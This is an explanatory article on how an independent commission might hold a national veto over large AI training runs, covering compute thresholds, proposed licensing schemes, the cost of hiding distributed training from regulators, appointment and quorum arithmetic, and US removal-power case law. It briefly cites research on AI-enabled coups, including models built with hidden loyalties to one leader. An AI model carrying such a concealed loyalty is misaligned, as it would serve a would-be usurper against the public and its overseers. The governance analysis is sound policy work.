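# Independent regulatory commissions as holders of a national veto over large AI training runs

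## What would it mean for a commission to hold a veto over AI training?

An independent regulatory commission is a government agency run jointly by several members, who are protected by statute from dismissal at will. The United States has used such commissions to regulate railways, broadcasting, stock markets and nuclear power. Under some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), a developer would need a commission's permission before training a very large AI model. The commission's members would therefore hold a compute veto, the power to prevent a model from being created by blocking the computation needed to train it.

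The obvious holder of a national veto over large AI training runs is a minister or department head who answers to the president or prime minister. A commission is the standard way to move such a decision outside that chain of command. How well a commission would work here depends partly on constitutional law, which changed in June 2026 when the US Supreme Court overruled the main precedent protecting commissioners from removal by the president. It also depends on practical questions, such as what exactly the commission would approve and how anyone would detect a developer who never applied for approval.

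### Training runs and the threshold

An AI model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust these numbers step by step until the model performs well. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Training uses more processing power, or compute, than any other part of AI development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

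A training run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The standard formula C = 6ND gives a good estimate before the run begins, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, which by the formula means roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,384 specialised chips for the run.

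*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains why those chips are normally kept in one place. During a run the chips constantly pass results to one another, and data centres connect them at 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times faster than a household internet line. At a single site, staff can also repair everything on the spot and chips can share memory, so the run recovers more easily when a chip fails. The resulting buildings are easy to notice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest data centre on its record has the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion.

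Many proposals focus on compute because it is easier to control than data and algorithms, which can be copied freely. A regulator can find a large cluster of chips, measure its output and restrict access to it, and only a few companies make the chips.

A law can therefore set a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who train above 10^26 FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the laws enacted in New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A training veto would also use a numerical threshold, but developers would need permission to train above it.

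A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it counted, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold of 10^25. At that growth rate, frontier training compute increases tenfold in about seventeen months. Someone must therefore have the authority to change the threshold, and whoever has it also decides, in effect, who needs the commission's permission.

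### An application and a vote

Suppose a statute sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and creates a five-member commission. A company plans a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives 1.2×10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold, so the company must apply. In its application, the company states the size of the run, the location of the chips, the tests it will perform during training, the people who will have access to the finished model, and the procedure for shutting the model down if the tests go badly. The commission's staff examine the application and may ask for more information before the members vote.

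If three commissioners vote in favour, the company gets its licence and can start the run. If three vote against, it may not start, but it can revise the plan or go to court. The commission may also reach no decision, because it has split two to two with a seat empty or because it lacks a quorum, the number of members who must take part before it can act. The statute therefore needs a default rule that either makes the run wait or lets it go ahead after some number of days. The choice of rule matters because a leader who controls appointments can prevent the commission from reaching a decision.

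### Legal and technical vetoes

In its ordinary form the veto is legal. Nothing physical prevents the company from switching on its chips without a licence, but doing so is an offence. Two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose penalties of this kind. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the pause and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. (Their regulator is a cabinet-level agency, so a president would control it directly.)

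A commission's legal veto depends on enforcement, and federal prosecutors work under an attorney general whom the president can dismiss. A company that trained without a licence because the president wanted it to would have little to fear while that president remained in office. Even a fully independent commission's refusal could go unenforced, unless the statute let the commission, or someone else outside the president's control, take the company to court.

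A technical veto would remove the need for a prosecutor. The idea comes from Sastry and colleagues, who describe dividing control of a "start switch" among several parties. Manufacturers would modify AI chips, and the software that runs them, so that a large job begins only when every designated party has cryptographically signed it with its own secret key. These parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open.

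Sastry and colleagues call the scheme speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. Requiring several signatures is attractive because it stops any one actor from going ahead alone, but they point out that it also gives each signatory enormous power over everyone else's research. To judge a run, the signatories would need to know a good deal about it, including commercial secrets. Cryptographic proofs that establish a fact about a planned run without revealing the rest might help, though they say this needs further research.

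Two years later, the hardware had made little progress. Rahman's 2026 review of ways to police AI chips discusses two mechanisms related to the start switch, both still proposals. With location verification, a chip answers timed signals from known servers, and the delay shows roughly where it is. With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless the authority periodically renews its licence. Rahman says location verification would be valuable only if manufacturers built it into a high enough share of chips. A commission that Congress created now would start with only a legal veto, and the many chips already in use would lack the lock even if new ones had it.

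### The danger, and two ways to abuse the veto

Most arguments for licensing AI training concern accidents, weapons or loss of human control, but the argument for keeping the licence away from the head of government is that he or she could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. A summary under the same title lists heads of state among the people most likely to try, along with military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and holds that it could happen in an established democracy. Even a dictator today needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI systems that did their work would remove that check.

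Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: developers could make an AI workforce loyal to one leader, build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or give a few people exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A veto over training addresses the third most directly, because a leader who wants a far more capable model than anyone else's must first have it trained. It does less to prevent the first two, because developers can change a model's behaviour after the main training run with comparatively little compute, and the veto does not cover models that have already finished training.

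A head of government could abuse the veto in two opposite ways. They could force through a run that ought to be refused, such as one for a government model with its safeguards removed. Or they could block the runs of rivals, such as companies that support the opposition, until a favoured developer is the only one at the frontier. Blocking rivals also produces exclusive access, and from outside it may look like strict safety regulation.

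A commission does not always protect equally against a leader who wants to force a training run through and one who wants to block it, because the protection depends on the voting rule. Suppose approval takes *k* votes out of *n*, and no run can start without approval. A leader then needs *k* loyal members to force a run through and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. These numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a commission of a given size, making one abuse harder makes the other easier. On a five-member commission that decides by simple majority, either takes three loyal members. If approval requires four votes, forcing a run takes four and blocking one takes two. The start switch is the extreme case because everyone must sign, so a leader must control all the key-holders to force a run but only one to stop it.

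The effect of empty seats also depends on whether training runs may proceed when the commission doesn't act. If they may not, a leader can block every private developer by leaving seats empty, without stopping the government's own runs if the statute exempts them. If runs are allowed by default, the leader's project can go ahead, but so can everyone else's.

A further asymmetry, which no voting rule can fix, is that a commission can block a leader's training run much more easily than it can ensure that a rival's goes ahead. An independent majority's refusal settles the matter, at least in law, but a rival whose run is approved still needs chips, electricity, permits and government contracts, all of which the executive can influence.

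### What makes a commission independent

Four features distinguish the commission model from an ordinary department. A commission has several members who decide by vote, so a leader has to win over more than one person. The members serve fixed terms and do not leave when a new government takes office. Their terms are staggered to end in different years, so no leader fills every seat at once. The members also have removal protection, so the president may dismiss them only for causes named in the statute, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Without removal protection, the other three features lose much of their force, because the president can dismiss members at will instead of waiting for their terms to end.

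Reformers tend to cite two American bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether anyone may build or operate a nuclear reactor, so it already holds a veto over a dangerous technology before it is used, and it employs engineers who can judge an application. The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is common enough in this field that Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to it. The Federal Reserve licenses nothing comparable, but reformers cite it because it has had to withstand political pressure. It sets interest rates, and presidents facing an election usually want them lower.

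Among the more concrete plans is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a campaign group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It would turn the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the Department of Commerce, into an independent agency that issues three kinds of licence:

- a training licence, for any model above 10^25 FLOP, for which the developer must present plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down;
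- a compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that run above 10^17 FLOP per second, who must track their hardware and know their customers;
- an application licence, for those who build products on a licensed model, with automatic approval where the product closely resembles one that already has a licence.

Together, the first two thresholds mean that no single unlicensed data centre could carry out a licensable run in a commercially sensible time. A data centre just under the compute limit would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout.

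Under ControlAI's plan, a panel of commissioners would lead the agency. The president would nominate them, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose the chair. Their terms would be staggered, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI uses the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, as its example, and the plan does not mention protecting commissioners from removal. This may be an oversight in a short policy paper, but under the plan as written, the president could argue for a right to dismiss the whole panel. A separate AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order dangerous models shut down, but the plan does not explain how the board would be appointed. In a footnote, ControlAI concedes that Congress might prefer to leave the agency inside Commerce or another department.

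Congress has so far leaned towards a regulator under presidential control rather than an independent commission. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three serious federal bills as of 4 December 2026, all of which put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing scheme, but it would require approval before a developer releases a model, not before training. Hashim and colleagues remark that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In Britain, ControlAI now asks for something stronger than licensing. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligent AI and restrict its precursors.

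### What a compute threshold misses

All of this assumes the commission knows about the run. Rahman's paper is the most detailed attempt to work out what it would cost to hide one. The developer would use distributed training, with many small sites in place of one large data centre. Each site independently trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a heavily compressed summary of its changes. The sites average these changes and continue training from the result. Because they communicate rarely, an ordinary internet connection is enough.

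Rahman simulated an attempt to hide a training run from a regulator actively looking for it. The run could last up to two years and was split across sites that each had no more computing power than 16 H100 chips and connections of only 100 megabits per second. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP took 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. ControlAI's compute licence would begin at around a hundred H100s, about six times the simulation's limit per site, so hiding from that scheme should be even easier.

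The models would be worse than the raw totals suggest, because the small memory at each site keeps the model small and averaging many diverging copies wastes computation. By Rahman's estimate, the hidden 10^26 run yields a model about as good as an efficient centralised run of 2.1×10^25. The figures are also extrapolated well beyond experience, since the largest published run with this family of methods used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but the exact numbers above 10^26 very uncertain. The two-year limit also assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. At the present pace, the same reasoning gives a sensible maximum of about four and a half months, and a hidden run that short would need many more chips. For now, the threshold probably works at the very top of the range, where evasion costs billions, but works poorly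 near 10^25.

Better algorithms also weaken the compute threshold. Rahman uses an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes 10^25 FLOP this year would take about a ninth of that in two years. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as scaling keeps improving results. That answer fits the risk of a coup fairly well, because a lead over everyone else matters more there than any absolute level of ability. But it does not cover specialised models, which can be very good at one task with far less compute. A narrow system for cyber offence could help someone seize power while staying far below the threshold.

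Rahman expects two of the countermeasures, bandwidth limits and internet traffic monitoring, to achieve little. The more promising ones are a registry that tracks each chip from owner to owner, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, rewards for whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence and police work. These are sensible tools against a company that hides from the state. But the commission could not rely on several of them if a head of government hid a run from it, because the intelligence services and the police report to that person. It would need its own inspectors and its own chip registry, or it would have to rely on someone inside the project to come forward.

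## How do staggered terms and removal protection slow a takeover?

A new president who wants to control a commission through ordinary appointments has to wait for seats to open. Staggered terms determine how long that takes, and removal protection keeps the president from shortening the wait.

### The arithmetic of appointments

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members, who serve five-year terms starting on 1 July under its statute, published in the U.S. Code as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Nuclear Whistleblower Protection*. The first five members received terms of one to five years so that one term would end every 30 June. A president who takes office on 20 January therefore fills the first seat after about 5 months, the second after 17, and the third, which makes a majority, after 29. For a president inaugurated in January 2029, that would be the summer of 2031. Anyone who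 replaces a member mid-term serves only the remainder, so early departures don't change when the terms end.

Gaining a majority on the Federal Reserve Board takes much longer. It has seven governors with 14-year terms, and according to the Federal Reserve one term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. The same president would fill seats in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036, taking seven years to appoint a majority of four. A one-term president would appoint two of the seven governors.

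Suppose a commission has *n* seats (an odd number) and terms of *T* years, with evenly spaced expiries. If the first expiry comes *f* years after the inauguration, the president reaches a majority after *f* + *T*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*) years. The formula gives 5 months plus 2 years for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and 1 year plus 6 years for the Federal Reserve. If *f* stays the same, going from five seats to nine with five-year terms adds less than three months, while doubling the terms of a five-member commission adds two years. Congress could therefore slow the takeover of an AI commission far more by lengthening terms than by adding seats.

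These delays disappear if the president can dismiss members at will. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between employers and workers, has had both protected and unprotected officials. Its statute allows the president to dismiss board members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but a federal judge held that its general counsel, who acts as chief prosecutor, has no such protection. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) recounts that on his first day in office, Joe Biden dismissed the general counsel he had inherited. A whole body can lose its members almost as fast. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) compared archived copies of the website of the Federal Service Impasses Panel, whose members the president may dismiss at will, and found that every seat was filled on 27 January 2025 and all were empty by 16 February.

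Dismissal only empties seats, however. The president still needs the Senate to fill them, and that takes months.

### Inherited allies, resignations and the chair

Presidents usually start with some allies on a commission. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis 2008) measured how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain a majority from their own party on twelve commissions. It took 13 to 14 months on average after a change of party in the White House, and one or two months when the previous president came from the same party. Jimmy Carter never got a majority at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the only such case in the data. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority themselves.

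The relevant figure depends on what the president wants. Party colleagues will usually support the president's general policy, so a little over a year may be enough to loosen or tighten licensing as a whole. But a commissioner who knowingly approved a training run meant to help the president seize power would have to be much more loyal than an ordinary party colleague. For that case, 26 months is the better estimate, though it may still be too low because the Senate has to confirm each loyalist.

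For a time, new presidents waited longer for party majorities on commissions, as the Senate took longer to act on nominees. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush waited about 20 months. Using data from 2008 to 2021, Devins and Lewis estimate an average wait of 12 to 17 months for the same group of agencies, or 17 to 20 months when smaller agencies are included.

Early departures can help a new president, but less than the number of vacancies suggests. At the start of Trump's first term and Biden's term, the average commission had two vacancies. But in the longer historical data, the extra vacancies after the presidency changed parties were mostly in seats that the new president's own party had held, so filling them only restored its numbers. Members of the other party tended to stay, presumably because the new president would choose their successors. They left about four and a half months before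 their terms ended, compared with eleven months for members of the president's party.

That restraint may be weakening. In *Disappearing Commissioners*, Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe a wave of resignations among ordinary commissioners and suspect it is connected to the growing dominance of chairs. In the first months of 2025, four of the five members of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, resigned. Removal protection can't prevent resignations because it doesn't require members to stay.

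A president also doesn't have to wait for a majority before choosing who runs the commission. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers* section, the president designates one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members as its chair. Phillips (2024) cites an estimate that the president can probably replace at least 55 of 82 commission chairs at will, 31 of them without another Senate vote. Chairs have real power. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the chair appoints and supervises the staff. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the chair has few formal powers but largely controls the agenda. Within days of becoming FCC chair in 2017, Ajit Pai reversed an Obama-era effort to expand subsidised internet access.

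The chair of an AI commission could decide which engineers examined an application and when the members voted on it. The chair could therefore delay a rival's training run for months, but could not license the president's run without enough votes from the members. This makes the power to name the chair more useful for blocking training runs than for getting them approved.

### Party-balance rules

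No more than three of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members may belong to the same party. More than half of all federal multi-member agencies have a similar party-balance rule, according to *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018). ControlAI's plan for an AI regulator also includes one.

A cap on how many seats one party can hold can speed up a takeover. Feinstein and Hemel use the example of the SEC, which also has five seats and one term expiring each June. If Barack Obama had been free to fill all five seats with Democrats, Donald Trump would have faced five opponents when he took office in January 2017 and would have waited until June 2019 for a majority. With the cap, a new president faces at most three opponents and gains a majority when the first of their terms ends, which could be 5, 17 or 29 months after taking office. If the order of expiry were random,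 the average wait would be 11 months, plus any time for confirmation. The order is not quite random, because outgoing presidents usually put their own partisans in the seats with the most time left.

The stronger argument for the party-balance rule is that it gives seats to people who disagree with the president. Sceptics long doubted even this, since a president could choose members of the other party who agreed with the White House. A 1976 report for a Senate committee complained that presidents of both parties had avoided "bona fide, honest-to-God" opponents. To test the complaint, Feinstein and Hemel collected data on 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014 and estimated their political views from their campaign donations. Until the early 1990s the rules had at most a modest effect. From the mid-1990s presidents filled the other party's seats with people whose views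 differed sharply from their own. The most likely reason is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats had become scarce. Pressure from the Senate is a less likely cause, because the gap was no larger when the opposing party controlled it.

Commissioners may not vote as their donations suggest, though. Feinstein and Hemel point out that appointees may feel loyal to the president who chose them, as other researchers have found with Supreme Court justices. They also cite a study of the FCC in which commissioners' own party strongly predicted their votes, whichever party's president had appointed them. Some other analyses of the FCC's decisions find a less clear pattern.

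Two dissenters on an AI commission could not outvote three allies of the president, but they could read the application for a government model, see that the developer planned to remove the model's safeguards, and warn Congress. That ability would be very useful against a plot that depended on secrecy.

But the cap has two gaps. The essay *Paved in Good Intentions* notes that a president can apparently fill the remaining seats with like-minded independents. A president can also leave them empty, because the rule limits one party's seats without reserving any for the other. Piper reports in *Dismantling Independence* that the Senate has confirmed twelve Republicans and no Democrats to party-balanced boards since Trump returned to office in 2025, and counts nine boards and commissions with no opposition member.

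### Quorum and the default rule

Now suppose a president can dismiss members of the five-member AI commission at will, and its quorum is three. The effect of the dismissals depends on how many allies the president already has on the commission.

Suppose a president has two allies and three opponents on the commission. Dismissing all three opponents, like leaving their seats empty, would leave the two allies unable to act. If the commission's failure to decide counts as refusal, neither the president's favoured developer nor its rivals can start a new run. The president cannot yet give one developer an advantage, although a company that has already finished a large run keeps its lead. If failure to decide counts as permission after, say, 90 days, every project can start when the deadline passes, including the president's own.

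A president with three allies is in a much stronger position, because dismissing the other two members leaves exactly a quorum, and the three can license one run and refuse another as the president wishes. They could already outvote the other two, so dismissing them mainly removes witnesses. Neither default rule prevents either abuse, since the commission can decide every case, but the default does affect how openly the allies must act. If silence means refusal, they can block a rival by never voting on its application, whereas if silence means permission, they have to refuse it before the deadline, which gives the company a decision to challenge in court.

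| Members left after the dismissals | Silence as refusal | Silence as permission |
|---|---|---|
| Two allies, no quorum | Stops a forced run; lets the president block rivals | Stops a blockade; lets the president's run start |
| Three allies, a quorum | Stops neither abuse | Stops neither abuse, but allies must refuse rivals openly |

A president with two allies on the commission may do better to dismiss only two of the three opponents. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, three members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so, as Bednar and Phillips observe, two votes can be enough. Under the same rule, an AI commission would be left with two allies and one opponent, and the allies would win every vote two to one. The opponent could prevent this only by breaking the quorum, either by staying away or by resigning. A statute could close this route by requiring three votes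 in favour, however many members attended.

The quorum rule matters just as much. Of the 76 commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied, 28 have a statute that sets the quorum at a fixed number or at a majority of all seats, filled or vacant. Another 35 have no statutory quorum rule, and courts have generally let such commissions write their own. The SEC adopted a rule that when fewer than three members are in office, those remaining make a quorum, and a federal appeals court upheld it. In 2025, after Trump had dismissed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency announced that a single member could act alone. Under a rule like that, the president could dismiss members of an AI commission until one loyal member held the veto over training runs alone.

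The Supreme Court has been stricter where Congress has set a quorum by statute. The NLRB's statute requires three members, and in 2007 the board delegated its powers to a group of three so that two could continue when the third left. In *New Process Steel* (2010), the Court held that the two could not exercise the board's powers. But it left in place earlier delegations to staff, and appeals courts have since allowed NLRB staff to keep using delegated powers without a quorum. If a commission had let its staff director approve routine training runs, the director could therefore keep issuing licences after the commission lost its quorum, and the default rule would never apply to those runs.

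### Why acting officials cannot usually fill the seats

When the head of a department leaves, the president can normally install an acting replacement under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act without waiting for the Senate. The president cannot do this for most commissions, because 5 U.S.C. § 3349c exempts Senate-confirmed members of any multi-member body that "governs an independent establishment or Government corporation". A president who dismissed three commissioners therefore could not replace them with loyalists the same day.

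There are exceptions. In February 2025 Trump used acting appointments to restore the quorum of the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. The president might also be able to fill an AI commission with acting members if Congress put it inside the Commerce Department, where all three serious federal bills would place their regulator. The list of exclusions in section 3349c has a separate line for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which sits within the Department of Energy, and Congress would be wise to add one for the AI commission to prevent this.

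The Constitution also lets the president make temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, but Bednar and Phillips report that the Senate has not allowed any since 2012. It has blocked them by holding brief formal sessions, a practice that a Senate loyal to the president could end.

Since nobody can fill the seats temporarily, a president can also disable a commission by not nominating anyone. If terms expired on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's schedule, a full commission would fall below three members after 29 months. A commission that began with two vacancies, the recent average, would do so after 5 months. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because of delayed confirmations, and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases.

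Removal protection does not stop a president from leaving seats empty when terms expire, but a holdover clause can. Members of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's board, for example, may stay after their terms end until a successor takes office. Under such a clause, a president who refuses to nominate anyone leaves the old members in place.

### The National Labor Relations Board in 2025

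Only three of the NLRB's five seats were filled in January 2025, so the board lost its quorum when Trump dismissed one member, the Democrat Gwynne Wilcox. The quorum returned for short periods while she challenged her removal in court, and Bednar and Phillips date the loss from 28 March. The board's statute has no holdover clause, so the Republican Marvin Kaplan had to leave when his term ended in August, and a single Democrat remained.

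The Senate confirmed two new members on 18 December, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Regains Quorum, Trump Nominees Confirmed By Senate* (2025). They took their seats on 7 January 2026, just over nine months after 28 March and more than eleven months after the dismissal. The Senate was responsible for only part of the delay, since Trump did not name the two until July, as the law firm Proskauer's *New Year, New Board* notes.

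The agency's regional offices still investigated some complaints and ran workplace elections, but the board could not issue final decisions. When the new members arrived, hundreds of cases were waiting, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026). Even then, Morgan Lewis' *The Board Is Back* (2025) notes, the two Republicans lacked the three-member majority needed to overturn precedents from the Biden years.

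A gap of that length would do more damage in AI than in labour law. Without a quorum, the commission could not raise its compute threshold, so more and more runs would need a licence that nobody could issue. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, frontier training compute would more than triple in nine months. If the commission's silence counted as refusal, a blocked company would fall that far behind any exempt government project.

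## How did American courts treat removal protection before 2025?

A statute that lets the president dismiss commissioners only for cause gives them little protection if the courts find it unconstitutional. Apart from impeachment, the US Constitution doesn't mention the removal of executive officials. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the president, who must see that the laws are carried out. Article I lets Congress pass the laws "necessary and proper" for running the government, including laws that create offices. Between 1926 and 2021 the Supreme Court decided eight main cases on how far Congress could protect the holders of those offices from removal. It changed its approach more than once, and the majority and dissent in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) disagreed about what the earlier cases meant.

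### The postmaster and the trade commissioner

In 1917 Woodrow Wilson appointed Frank Myers to a four-year term as postmaster of Portland, Oregon. Wilson's administration dismissed him in February 1920 without seeking the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost salary, and his estate continued the case after he died. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the estate in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the president has the exclusive power to remove executive officers whom he appointed with the Senate's consent, because removal is part of the executive power and the Senate's role in appointments doesn't extend to it.

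After *Myers*, Congress could still regulate the removal of lower officials if it let a department head appoint them. The 1876 act had given the Senate a part in dismissals, so Taft did not have to rule on a law that only listed the permitted causes for removal. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that his sweeping language suggested such a law might be invalid too.

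A law of that kind reached the Court nine years later. It protected the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from removal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Herbert Hoover had reappointed one of them, William Humphrey, for a term ending in September 1938. In July 1933 Franklin Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign, saying he wanted people of his own choosing. He did not criticise Humphrey's conduct, but wrote in a later letter that "your mind and my mind" did not go along together on the commission's policies. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him on 7 October without citing any of the three causes. Until his death four months later, Humphrey insisted that he was still a commissioner, and his executor then sued for the unpaid salary.

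In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the government argued that the statute's list of causes for removing FTC commissioners did not limit the president. The Supreme Court had read a similar list that way in 1903, in a case about a customs appraiser. But the appraiser had no fixed term, so a binding list would have given him the job for life. FTC commissioners had seven-year terms, so the Court concluded that Congress meant the listed causes to be the only grounds for removal. After that ruling, the safest way to protect a commissioner was to write both a fixed term and a list of causes into the statute.

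The Court then unanimously upheld the restriction. Justice George Sutherland limited *Myers* to "purely executive officers", such as postmasters, and held that the FTC did other kinds of work. Its statute banned "unfair methods of competition" without defining them, and Sutherland called the commission's work of filling in the details partly "quasi-legislative" and partly "quasi-judicial". He also held that the commission acted as a legislative agency when it investigated companies and reported to Congress, and as an aid to the courts when judges in antitrust suits asked it to propose a suitable order. He concluded that it exercised "no part of the executive power". Congress could require such a body to act independently of the president, and could protect its members from removal because people who hold office at someone else's pleasure can't be relied on to resist that person.

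Under *Humphrey's Executor*, the validity of a removal restriction depended on "the character of the office". Justice Sutherland's opinion left later cases to settle the "field of doubt" between a postmaster, whom the president could remove at will, and a trade commissioner, whom Congress could protect from removal.

Humphrey's estate was entitled to his unpaid salary, but the ruling came almost twenty months after his dismissal. Large training runs last weeks or months, so the run in dispute might finish long before a dismissed AI commissioner won a case that slow.

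### Why the categories were hard to apply

At first the courts applied *Humphrey's Executor* broadly. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), Dwight Eisenhower had dismissed a member of a three-member commission that decided compensation claims arising from the Second World War. The statute had no provision on removal, but the Court ruled against the president, again unanimously. It reasoned that Congress wanted the commission to judge claims on their merits, and that members who feared dismissal could not do so freely.

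ControlAI's plan for an AI regulator does not mention removal protection. Before 2025, a dismissed member could have cited *Wiener* to argue that Congress must have meant to protect the panel, because deciding licence applications made it a kind of court. Protection for members of the SEC, ControlAI's model, rests on a similar inference, because the SEC's statute has no removal clause either. But an inference is a weak basis for protecting members who hold a power this important, especially as a licensing panel would also write rules and inspect companies.

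Sutherland's categories were hard to use because most agencies do several kinds of work, often on the same matter. If an AI commission raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it would be making a rule for everyone, much as a legislature does. If it held a hearing on one company's application, it would be acting much like a court. In both cases it would also be carrying out a statute Congress had passed, which is what executing the law ordinarily means.

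In 1935 the FTC could already charge a business with an unfair practice, hold the hearing itself, order the business to stop, and ask an appeals court to enforce the order. In a footnote to a 1988 decision, the Supreme Court accepted that these powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree". In 2013 it went further and described agencies' rulemaking and adjudication as exercises of executive power, whatever form they take. On that view, *Humphrey's Executor* relied on a mistaken description of the FTC's powers when it protected the agency.

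In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held, without relying on these categories, that Congress cannot give executive work to an official whom Congress itself can dismiss. A 1985 law had let the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's auditing office, specify cuts in federal spending, and Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for listed causes. Congress could limit the president's reasons for dismissing a commissioner, but under *Myers* and *Bowsher* it could not take part in the decision. This ruled out requiring the Senate's approval before the president could dismiss a member, an obvious safeguard for an AI commission.

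### Principal and inferior officers

The next two cases depended partly on the distinction between principal and inferior officers. The president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may allow the president alone, a court or a department head to appoint inferior officers. Since 1997 the Court has distinguished them mainly by asking whether a principal officer directs and supervises the person's work. An AI commission's chief inspector would therefore be an inferior officer. The commissioners would be principal officers if no one else in the executive branch could overrule their votes.

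As early as 1886 the Court had allowed Congress to protect one inferior officer, a naval cadet-engineer, from removal. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) involved a much more powerful one, the independent counsel, who investigated and prosecuted crimes by senior members of the government. The attorney general could remove the counsel only for good cause. Prosecution is clearly executive work, so the old categories could not justify this restriction. The Court instead asked whether it would "impede the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty", and upheld it with one dissent. The Court thought the restriction would not do so, because the counsel had a limited job and no authority over general policy, and the attorney general could still dismiss a counsel who broke the law or neglected the work.

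*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) set a limit on this approach. The board regulated the firms that audit public companies. Only the SEC could dismiss board members, and only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. If the president believed that a board member had neglected the job but the SEC disagreed, the president could not dismiss the member, or dismiss the commissioners merely for disagreeing. The Court held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection, so that the SEC could dismiss them at will, and left the commissioners' protection in place.

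After 2010, an AI commission's chief inspector could not safely have the same protection from removal as the commissioners. If the commissioners were protected, they would need to be able to dismiss the inspector at will, and a majority loyal to the president could then dismiss an inspector for awkward findings.

### *Seila Law* and *Collins*

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) under a single director with a five-year term and the same removal protection as an FTC commissioner. In 2017 the bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that provided legal services to people in debt. The firm refused, arguing that the director's removal protection was unconstitutional. It could make this argument even though no president was trying to dismiss the director, because the demand itself affected the firm. A developer whose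 application had been rejected could have challenged the structure of an AI commission in the same way.

The firm won by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts treated the president's unrestricted removal power as the general rule and the earlier cases as two exceptions. One exception covered inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The other covered "multimember expert agencies that do not wield substantial executive power". A single director of a powerful agency fit neither exception, and Roberts refused to create a third.

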